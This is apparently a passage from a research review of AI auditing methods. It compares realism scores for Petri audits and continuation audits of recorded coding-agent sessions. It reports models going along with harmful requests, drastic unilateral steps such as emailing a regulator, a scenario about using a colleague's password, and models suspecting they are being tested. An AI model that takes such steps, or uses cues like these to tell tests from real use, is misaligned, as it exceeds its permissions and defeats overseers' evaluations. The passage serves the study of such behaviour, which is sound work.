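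Ahlqvist and colleagues improved the auditor's steps one at a time. For each step, the auditor writes four drafts, and a copy of the model under test criticises them. After two rounds of revision, the copy picks the draft that looks most like real use. The table gives the realism win rates, again with the model under test as judge.

| Model under test | Standard Petri | With revised steps |
|---|---|---|
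| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All of these are still far below 50%. The scores may also be slightly inflated, because the same model chose the drafts and judged the result. Revision tended to make audits depart from their seeds, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many branches, they found more concerning behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. Steered diffusion models and refitted GANs involve much the same trade-off between finding failures and keeping inputs realistic.

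Making the audits more realistic also changed which faults appeared. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests placed inside routine work. GPT-5.5 looked better because the revised audits no longer produced scenarios with blatant wrongdoing and nobody to consult. Much of its earlier misconduct had consisted of drastic steps in those scenarios, such as emailing a regulator. Such scenarios may be rare in practice, but a tester looking for the worst case would still want to include them.

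### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, take recorded sessions between programmers and a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and let an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the agent's own password fails but a colleague's password is in a nearby file, and the audit records whether the agent uses it.

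In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for Petri audits built from scratch on the same scenarios. Across all 900 audits, no model wrote that it was in a test, but five wrote that they suspected it. One of the five wrote that a made-up file identifier looked like a fake value.

The judge read the real opening together with the short continuation, which makes the win rate less impressive. Differences between the original sessions explained 92% of the variation in the scores, so the judge may have been scoring mostly the real opening. A harder test would show the judge only the new turns, next to the real turns they replaced.

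Like a local search around a real image, this method starts from something that certainly occurred but reaches only situations close to the recorded ones. Lim and Neo used three scenarios and 100 English-language sessions from public code repositories. The agent had written all the code in every session. The scenario largely determined how often a model misbehaved, with rates from 1% to 94%, so the average over a different set of scenarios could have been almost any rate.
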